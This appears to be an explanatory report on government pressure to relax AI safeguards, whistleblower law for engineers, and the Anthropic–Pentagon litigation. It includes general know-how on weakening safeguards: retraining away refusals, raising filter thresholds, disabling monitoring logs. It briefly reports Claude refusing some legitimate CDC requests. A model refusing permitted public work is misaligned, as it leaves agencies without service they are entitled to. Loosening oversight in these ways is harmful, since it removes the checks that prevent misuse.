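# Whistleblower protection and pressure on AI engineers to relax safeguards for government clients

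## How AI companies limit government use of their models

Armies, intelligence services and civilian agencies buy access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic said US national security agencies used Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The companies limit how their models can be used, and some governments want fewer limits. When a company agrees to loosen one, the employee who has to make the change may think it is illegal, dangerous or a breach of the company's public promises. Whistleblower law, which forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger, protects such employees only in some situations.

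A safeguard is a limit on what customers may use an AI system for or on what the system will do. A government client is a government body that buys or uses the system, or a contractor acting for one. Contractors can matter a good deal. Anthropic, for example, first reached classified work through a partnership with the data analytics company Palantir (Urwin, 2026, *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why*). Companies put safeguards in five places: the published usage policy, the contract, the model's training, the filters around the model, and monitoring after delivery. Different people can loosen each of them, and the work ranges from editing a document to retraining a model.

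### Policy and contract

A company's usage policy publicly lists what customers may not do with its products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to design weapons, track people without their consent, or compile dossiers on individuals to surveil or harm them. It also forbids battlefield management and predictive policing. Management can loosen such a policy on its own by rewriting it or granting an exception. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor the restrictions by contract for certain government customers if it judges the remaining limits adequate.

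Anthropic has used that right since 2024, when it announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, for example to uncover covert influence campaigns or human trafficking. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists the criteria: how well the model suits the task, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the protections against misuse and error, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. As of December 2025, the bans on domestic surveillance, weapons design, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations still applied to these customers. Lawyers and policy staff write each exception, and engineers at most record which accounts it covers.

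AI companies can also limit government use through their contracts. Changing a contract takes both sides' agreement, but a large buyer can make its preferred wording a condition of the sale. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the US government, spent 2026 writing a standard clause for AI purchases. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final version, in effect since 19 October 2026, takes precedence over any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service. When a new contract is signed, an engineer's task is usually to configure the client's account to match the terms management has accepted.

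### "Any lawful use"

Recent disputes have centred on the contract phrase "any lawful use", which lets the government use a system for every purpose the law allows, whatever the supplier's own policy says. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted the phrase in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. In it, the Secretary of War required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days to put the phrase into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the department broke with the company.

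Under such a term, the law sets the outer limit on use, and the agency's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law permits. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* describes this as shifting responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. The remaining protection depends on how much the law forbids, which on some questions is little.

A contract can permit all lawful uses and still set some limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that permits "all lawful purposes" and then bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department can rewrite some of those rules, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not widen what the department may do. On 2 March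 2026 the company added more direct language on surveillance, under which the department understands the agreement to prohibit deliberate tracking of US persons, including with purchased personal data.

### Limits inside the system

A model may still refuse requests from a client licensed to use it for any lawful purpose. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and that training shapes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model produces. If only the developer can retrain a model, only the developer can change its weights to loosen these refusals. An engineer would be told to collect examples of requests the model now declines, pair them with full answers, and train the model on them until the refusals fade, or to build a separate version for one client. Anthropic has supplied custom models to national security customers, though a custom model is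 not necessarily more permissive. OpenAI says it gives the Pentagon no model without safety training.

Filters are easier to change. A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks a request before the main model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it, and blocks what it classifies as prohibited. An engineer might loosen one by raising the score at which it blocks, deleting a category from its list, or exempting a single client's account. Loosening a filter is not sinister in itself, since filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic has programmes that let vetted cybersecurity and life-science customers apply for adjusted safeguards.

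The GSA's drafts show why the difference between training and filters matters. In its March draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the GSA asked for an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It said the system must not refuse requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) interpreted the draft as affecting filters and other guardrails "at the inference level", while the model is answering. On that reading, a supplier might have had to switch off its filters even if it left the model's trained refusals in place.

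After industry objected, the GSA issued a revised draft in June that contained neither the "any lawful" licence nor the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that this draft limited the government's licence to the purposes of the particular contract. The final clause also requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days of any material change that decreases safety guardrails, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A civilian agency may therefore want to know that a filter has become weaker, even if a different client asked for the change.

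AI companies' contracts differ on who can order a safety filter loosened. Axios, in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), relayed a report by The Information that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its own. According to contract wording quoted by 9to5Google, Google must help adjust "its AI safety settings and filters" whenever the government asks. If that is right, a Google engineer could be assigned a change requested by the government that Google was already obliged to help make. At OpenAI, management would first have to decide whether to agree to the change.

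Finally, company staff and automated systems monitor customers' use of a model for forbidden uses, and the company can respond to what they find. Anthropic's Safeguards Team may warn a user or slow, suspend or end their access. A company can weaken monitoring by keeping fewer logs or ignoring alerts, and so can a client that insists on confidentiality or runs the model where the company can't see how it is used. The "eyes off" rules in the GSA's March draft let a supplier's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and required them to log each look. An engineer might be told to turn off logging for one account, send alerts to the client instead of the company's own reviewers, or package the model for the client's own network.

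In classified work, the supplier may be unable to see how its model is used. Axios, in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026), reported on a court filing in which Anthropic argued that it has no visibility into its technology, and no technical means of controlling it or shutting it down, once the Pentagon has deployed it. OpenAI designed its arrangement to address this problem. It delivers its models only through the cloud, runs and updates the filters itself, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. Urwin quotes Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, as saying, "Deployment architecture matters more than contract language." Both companies had an interest in making these arguments, since Anthropic was answering the charge that it meddled in military operations and Mulligan was defending an unpopular deal. But their accounts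 are consistent. A supplier that can't observe the use of its model has no independent way to tell whether the client is keeping to the contract, however strict the wording.

### From the client to the engineer

Pressure to loosen a safeguard usually reaches engineers through their company's management. The government client may write terms into a tender, ask for a change during a contract, or threaten to take its business elsewhere. If management agrees, a manager tells an engineer to make the change. The instruction may look like any other piece of work, such as changing a setting for one account by Friday. The engineer may never meet the client or learn what the client plans to do.

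Contract law, procurement law and the constitution govern the relationship between the government and an AI company. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company went to court in its own name. That label is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows the government to exclude the supplier. Whistleblower law mostly concerns how an employer treats a worker, including dismissal, demotion and the loss of pay or shares. It gives a company no right to resist a government's demands, and it does not make an instruction to relax safeguards unlawful. An engineer can therefore win a claim for wrongful dismissal while the safeguards stay relaxed.

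The two links are less separate for engineers who work alongside the client. OpenAI's agreement provides for placing engineers with security clearances in the government. Because the government grants those clearances, the client has some influence over these engineers' careers independently of their employer. Other statutes cover officials inside the client agency who object to a use.

### Four ways to respond

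An engineer who objects to an instruction can report it, refuse it, protest against it or leak it. The law treats these four acts very differently, although people often call all of them whistleblowing.

Reporting means telling someone with authority to examine the matter, such as a manager, a compliance office, a regulator or an inspector general (an official who investigates a government agency from within). If the report's subject, its recipient and the worker's grounds for making it meet a statute's conditions, it is a protected disclosure, and the employer may not punish the worker for it. Refusing means declining to carry out an instruction. A worker can refuse a task without reporting it, or report it and still carry it out, so protection for one act doesn't automatically cover the other.

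Protesting means objecting openly to a decision, either to change it or to put a disagreement on record. After Google's deal with the Pentagon, Google DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it, and called the outcome "Shameful" (Fortune, 2026). Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had earlier signed a petition asking their companies to take Anthropic's position. A protester needn't allege that anyone broke the law, so a protest may fall outside statutes written for reports of wrongdoing.

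Leaking means passing confidential information to someone not authorized to receive it, typically a journalist. Even if the information is true and important, a worker who leaks it may lose the protection they would have had if they had sent it to an authorized recipient, a person or body to whom the law allows that particular report. Leaking classified material can also be a crime. An open letter that quotes a confidential contract is both a protest and a leak.

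### The filter example

A hypothetical case helps to compare these rules. An engineer at an AI company maintains a filter that blocks requests to build profiles of named individuals. The filter scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks any that score above 60. A manager tells the engineer to raise the cut-off to 95 for one client, an intelligence agency that wants to compile individual files on large numbers of named people, combining their messages, movements and contacts.

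In variant A, the profiling breaks a statute because the people live in the United States and the agency feeds the system private communications it intercepted without the court order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required.

In variant B, the profiling is lawful but contradicts the company's published policy. The agency has bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and no statute forbids the purchase or the analysis. The company's policy contains a ban like Anthropic's on tracking people without their consent, which expressly covers the analysis of data already collected. Management has signed an "any lawful use" contract without changing the policy on its website.

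In variant C, the profiling is lawful and within company policy, but the engineer believes it is dangerous. The people being profiled are foreigners abroad, and the company has published an exception for foreign intelligence analysis and written it into this client's contract. The engineer has seen the model merge the records of people who share a name, and fears that the agency will detain or attack the wrong people.

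The change to the filter is the same in all three variants. Variant A differs from the others in where the people live, how the agency got its data and what a court authorized, all of which the agency may keep secret. The only differences between B and C can be one published exception and a contract that the engineer has never read. An engineer who has only the manager's instruction may be unable to tell which variant applies.

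## What counts as pressure to relax a safeguard

A government puts pressure on an AI company when it demands that the company weaken a safeguard and the company would lose something by refusing. The demand may come through a contractor or a regulator, as long as it is traceable to a state. The loss may be one sale, a line of business or access to a country's market. It can also extend well beyond the disputed sale, as it did when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such pressure isn't necessarily improper, since an agency may have a good reason for wanting a filter loosened. It counts as pressure whether or not the company gives in.

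In the filter example, the agency's threat to cancel its contract would count as pressure, but a court order to make the change or a proposal from the company's own sales team would not. The manager would give the engineer the same instruction in all three cases.

### Requirements, orders and changes of mind

Government buyers have many ordinary requirements, such as a security certificate, support staff with clearances or servers in a particular country. A supplier that can't meet them loses the sale, but meeting them doesn't weaken any limit on the product. A buyer that makes a looser filter a condition of the sale is applying pressure, though the pressure is mild when the supplier has plenty of other customers.

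When a company stands to lose only the sale, a government's demand is arguably normal bargaining, since any customer may walk away from a product it dislikes. But governments can also investigate a company, deny it a licence or exclude it from a market, which private customers can't do. It therefore helps to consider what a government demanded separately from what it could do to a company that refused.

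A binding legal order is harder to tell apart from pressure because it also comes from a state, may weaken a safeguard and usually carries a penalty. A company may lawfully refuse to give in to pressure and accept the consequences, but it breaks the law if it defies a valid order. An order can also make lawful what would otherwise be a crime. In variant A of the filter example, the profiling was illegal because the agency had no court order for its interceptions.

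Finally, a company may loosen a safeguard for commercial reasons, either because a rival has done so or because it hopes to attract government customers who have not yet asked for anything. This does not count as pressure, because no government has demanded the change. However, outsiders seldom see the negotiations and may not be able to tell whether there was a demand. Management's own account is not much help, since a company can blame the government for an unpopular decision or present a concession as its own idea. Tenders, contract drafts and court filings are better evidence.

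Four disputes from 2015 to 2018 show how these distinctions work in practice. They concerned protections for email accounts, phones, cloud computing and web search, and none involved a large language model.

### Yahoo's email scanner

In 2015 Yahoo secretly built a program that searched all its customers' incoming email for a string of characters supplied by US intelligence, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail Users* (2016). Two former employees and a third person, all unnamed, told Reuters that the demand came from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI, as a classified directive to Yahoo's lawyers, and that chief executive Marissa Mayer decided to comply. Without involving the company's security team, she and the general counsel, Ron Bell, asked the engineers who ran the email service to write a program that would pick out matching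 messages and store them for remote retrieval.

The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, resigned when he learned that Mayer had authorized the program. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. If that is right, Yahoo had not involved the people best placed to catch the flaw.

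Yahoo called the Reuters report "misleading" and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems". Fowler and Liedtke (2016), in *Reported Yahoo email scanning revives surveillance concerns*, pointed out that this stopped short of a denial. Yahoo's statement was also in the present tense, so it did not rule out earlier scanning. IBTimes UK's *Yahoo and ACLU challenge US government to declassify forced surveillance orders* relayed reports that the security team had removed the program after finding it.

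The New York Times gave a milder account, summarized by Stanford Law School, in which Yahoo adapted an existing filter for spam and child pornography to look for a digital "signature" tied to a state-sponsored terrorist organization. The Justice Department had obtained an individualized order from a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, and Yahoo could not lawfully disclose it. Reason's *Say 'Hi' to the NSA in Your Next Email* relates that sources inside Yahoo disputed that the change was small. They told Motherboard that the program was "buggy" and looked like a rootkit, software that intruders use to hide their control of a machine.

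Reuters' sources did not say why Yahoo left out its security team. The journalist Declan McCullagh speculated, according to IAPP, that few Yahoo employees held the clearances needed to see classified material, so the company bypassed its security staff and used other engineers. Whether or not he was right, secrecy rules can exclude likely objectors even if no one intends to silence them.

If the New York Times was right about the court order, Yahoo was legally compelled to comply, but it could still have challenged the order. Some surveillance law experts told Reuters that Yahoo could have objected to the breadth of the search and to having to write a special program, while others defended its decision to comply. Some employees thought Yahoo would have won, but the executives expected to lose. They had some reason to, since Yahoo had fought an earlier surveillance demand and lost in 2008,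 when the court ordered it to cooperate or pay $250,000 for every day it withheld its customers' data, as Mother Jones (2014) reported.

Yahoo asked the director of national intelligence in October 2016 to declassify the order, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The director's office answered the allegations only in general terms, stating that its surveillance targets specific individuals and does not use "generic key words or phrases". The digital rights group EFF argued that the public needed to see the order itself because press accounts differed so much. An email engineer at Yahoo in 2015 may have known less about the order than reporters did a year later.

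### The FBI and Apple

After a terrorist attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI seized an iPhone that one of the attackers had used but could not get past its passcode. The phone imposed delays between attempts and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to disable the automatic erasure, remove the delays that the software added, and let the FBI submit passcodes electronically instead of by hand. With those changes, the FBI could try every combination by computer.

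The order proposed that Apple write software that would run only on that phone. It gave Apple five business days to object if it thought the task unreasonably burdensome. The order was addressed to the company and named no engineer.

Apple's management, unlike Yahoo's, objected to the order and did so publicly. Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the software a backdoor that could unlock other iPhones if it got into the wrong hands. It also complained that the engineers who had built the phone's encryption would have to weaken it. In a court brief the following month, Apple (2016) compared the order to forcing someone to carry out a contract for personal services, which courts are reluctant to do, especially when the work takes skill and judgment.

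In the brief, Apple's lawyers also accused the government of making an implicit threat. If Apple did not write the software, they said, the government would seek the iPhone's source code and the private electronic signature Apple uses to sign its software. They were interpreting a footnote in the government's filing. If they were right, the government was adding pressure to an order whose legality was still in dispute.

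The New York Times interviewed more than half a dozen current and former Apple employees for *Apple Encryption Engineers, if Ordered to Unlock iPhone, Might Resist* (2016), which the human rights group Equipo Nizkor reposted. Some said they might refuse the work if Apple lost in court, and others said they might quit. Apple had told the court that it would need six to ten engineers for up to a month. Few employees had the necessary expertise, so a handful of refusals could have caused serious problems. But the legal penalty would have fallen on the company. Riana Pfefferkorn, a cryptography fellow at Stanford, said a judge who thought Apple was delaying could impose daily penalties on it, according to an extract that Stanford CIS published.

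An outside vendor showed the FBI a way into the phone on 20 March 2016, and a week later the government told the court that it no longer needed Apple. On 29 March the judge vacated the order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). She never ruled on whether the government could lawfully make Apple write the software.

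*A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's inspector general, found that the FBI had told the truth when it said it had no way into the phone, but that the unit responsible for the phone had not tried every option. The head of another FBI unit knew of a vendor that was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution, but he began contacting vendors only days before the government went to court. The head of the responsible unit admitted that he was frustrated when the vendor's success ended the case against Apple. The FBI denied that the vendor's work had been delayed. Even so, officials had not checked properly before they told a court that only Apple could help, and neither Apple nor its engineers could have known that.

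### Google's isolated cloud

In early 2018, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports the refusal based on accounts from four current and former employees who asked for anonymity. Google wanted the feature so it could compete for sensitive government work, including parts of a Pentagon cloud contract worth more than $10 billion. The engineers, whom colleagues called the Group of Nine, did not want to help the government wage war.

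The engineers who refused to build the feature got at least some of what they wanted. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had told them the company would postpone it. Another said the group had reduced its scope. Bloomberg could not establish whether Google had dropped the feature or still planned to build it, and noted that other engineers could easily do the work. The employees said their refusal helped set off the wider protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, which Google decided not to renew.

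Google's push for an air gap was not pressure to relax a safeguard under the definition above. Bloomberg does not describe an official demanding it or management bypassing anyone. Google's managers were trying to meet a standard market requirement. GeekWire described an air gap as a requirement for military and intelligence cloud services, and Amazon and Microsoft already had the certification to hold such data. An air gap also adds protection, and the engineers objected to what the customer would do with the more secure product.

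If a government agency insists on running an AI model on a sealed network, an engineer could reasonably see the request as pressure to relax a safeguard, even if the agency cares only about security. A sealed network improves security, but it can also prevent the supplier from monitoring the model.

### Google's search engine for China

In the Chinese case the state was a regulator rather than a customer. Google had closed its censored Chinese search engine in 2010, citing censorship and the hacking of activists' email. In 2016 a few executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, began planning a new one under the code name Dragonfly. From early 2017 engineers worked on an app that would blacklist thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest", link searches to users' phone numbers, and track users' location. Google needed approval from officials in Beijing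 to launch it.

The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) draws on accounts from four people who worked on Dragonfly. One of them, the engineer Yonatan Zunger, spoke on the record. His job was to write the project's privacy review, and he said that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted it to be a formality. Zunger said that when Beaumont heard what the privacy and security teams planned to examine, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The finished review warned that Google would have to operate as part of an authoritarian system of policing and surveillance, with little or no ability to contest government requests. Zunger had planned to present the review to Pichai and other senior leaders, but they held the meeting in June 2017 without notifying him or the security team.

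Three other sources backed Zunger's account of Beaumont, who did not respond to The Intercept. Caesar Sengupta, another Google executive with a leading role in Dragonfly, claimed on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security" (Gallagher, 2018, *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*).

The Intercept revealed Google's project to build a censored search engine for China in August 2018, and human rights groups, US senators and many of Google's own staff condemned it. According to two of The Intercept's sources, an internal complaint effectively ended the work. GigaLaw's *Google Shuts Down Project for Censored Search Engine in China* (2018) summarizes how members of the privacy team discovered that colleagues had hidden from them a data analysis system used to develop the search engine, and how Google had to shut down the system after they complained. Executives had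 tried to avoid internal review in 2017, but it stopped them in the end, although by then the project was public and under widespread attack.

Google's decision to return to China was partly a response to pressure and partly a commercial change of mind. China demanded censorship from any search engine that wanted to operate there, and refusal meant staying out of the market. Google had accepted that since 2010, but then chose to go back. The Intercept describes no Chinese request to weaken the privacy team's review. Google's own executives seem to have weakened it because they feared that opposition inside the company would slow them down.

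### Evidence about individual engineers

Showing that government pressure reached an individual engineer would require evidence of an instruction to that person to weaken a safeguard, a link between the instruction and a government's demand, and a threat or penalty for refusing. None of the four cases provides evidence of all three. The best evidence would be emails, task assignments and contract terms.

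The Yahoo case comes closest to an instruction to relax a safeguard. Yahoo's email engineers built what a government directive called for, but Reuters does not report that any of them objected or that anyone threatened them. Stamos did object, but nobody had asked him to write the program, and he left by his own choice. He did not mention any problems at Yahoo when he announced that month that he had joined Facebook, so his departure would have looked like an ordinary career move without Reuters' unnamed sources.

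The Apple employees were discussing an instruction they never received. The Google cloud engineers refused actual work, but no government had demanded it of them, and Bloomberg reports no punishment. If anything, the refusal made them heroes to like-minded colleagues.

Dragonfly is the only case with an explicit threat. Three sources told The Intercept that some team members had heard they would lose their jobs if they broke the project's confidentiality rules. The threat came from Google and covered disclosure, not refusal to work on the project. Zunger later wrote a critical review and left for another job, though he said he would probably have resigned in protest otherwise.

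More recent testimony is no stronger. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, signed a 2026 letter against classified military work. According to The Next Web, she told Bloomberg that the main response to staff concerns had been to encourage employees to trust leadership to sign good contracts. That is reassurance from management, not an order to change a safeguard.

There is good evidence that governments press companies, and fairly good evidence that managers sometimes exclude the staff most likely to object. But none of these cases includes a documented example of an engineer being punished for refusing to weaken a safeguard for a government client. Secrecy may partly explain this, since Yahoo could not discuss its order and Dragonfly's leaders often avoided taking notes in high-level meetings. Such punishments may also be rare, because a manager who expects an objection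 can usually give the task to someone else.

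## The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic and the court rulings

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of government pressure on an AI company, because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its emails and memoranda in court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed them in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The documents show a demand, a deadline and a penalty, all directed at the company. Lin's account does not mention anyone telling an engineer to weaken a safeguard.

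### A contract with two prohibitions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were much looser than its commercial policy and permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The last of these is a little surprising, since Anthropic's published list of exceptions still ruled out "malicious" cyber operations. Anthropic may have meant something different by that word, but staff who relied on the public list could easily have misjudged what military customers were allowed to do.

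The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but no technical control enforced either prohibition. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the scoring system couldn't block anything. For a long time the department did not treat the prohibitions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

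The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued an "any lawful use" memorandum, which hardened the department's position.

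Amodei's objections were partly technical. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers.

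### The ultimatum and the penalty

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services for national defence. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, who was in the room, and the government did not dispute it.

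The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a designation would imply that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act would imply that it is essential. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court had to decide whether the government can use it to force a company to drop its usage restrictions. If he had issued a valid order, Anthropic's managers could have told an engineer that the company had to comply.

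Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

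Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the following day. The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, but the D.C. Circuit's opinion dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On the morning of 4 March, two days after writing the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

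Civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the GSA, also cut Anthropic off within days. More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

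### Why the department saw a risk

The department's premise is that a military must know its tools will work when it needs them. In his four-page memorandum, Michael argued that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. If he remembered correctly, Anthropic presumably meant the offer as a concession, but the department's worry is easy to understand, since a commander can't always wait for a supplier to answer.

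In Michael's other example, which was real, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny recounts that press reports Anthropic put in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The documents do not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's competence.

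In 2025 Claude also declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Still, the incident supports the department's point that a supplier's safeguards can unintentionally block legitimate public work.

The department's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence for its claim that it has no control over deployed models, and said that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before use. The government submitted nothing to contradict this. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future version.

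The second argument is harder to dismiss, because only Anthropic trains Claude and nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and rule out every hidden tendency. But the same is true of any company that sells the department a model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. The department's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

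Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the department without relying on claims of sabotage. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical system. This seems to me the department's best argument, but it justifies choosing another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with.

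### The California rulings

Hegseth's designation relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin heard the challenge to the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law Congress passed in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage. She also heard the challenges to Trump's government-wide ban and to Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked all three measures while the case went on. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and set out her reasoning in full.

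She applied the usual test for retaliation to the free-speech claim. A plaintiff must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same thing anyway.

The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had been debating in public how far the government should use advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern. The government did not contest that the measures would discourage speech. As evidence of motive, Lin noted that Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and that Michael had written that the risk increased when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

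The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term privately. Lin was not persuaded. The two prohibitions had been in place for two years, during which the department praised Claude and approved it for sensitive work. Nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's statement.

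The timing is more ambiguous than Lin's account suggests. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before that statement, and made it conditional on a contract term. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials may well have been angry about both the refusal and the publicity.

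Lin also considered whether a more lenient test should apply. Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or customer, because it has work to get done. She held that this leeway covers ending a contract, but not banning a company from all federal work or telling private firms to shun it. In her view, Anthropic would have won even under the lenient test, because the measures went far beyond anything needed to address a hypothetical risk of sabotage.

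Anthropic also won on claims that did not depend on free speech. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that definition. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, and he had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorized his ban on commercial dealings. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, as well as claims involving some agencies that had taken no final action.

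### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must bring challenges under that law directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

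The same judges ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude presented a risk covered by the law.

Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 act covers the risk that a person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile acts and requires bad intent. The majority, Katsas and Rao, gave the words their plainest meanings, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. CCIA reports that they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something,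 and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it.

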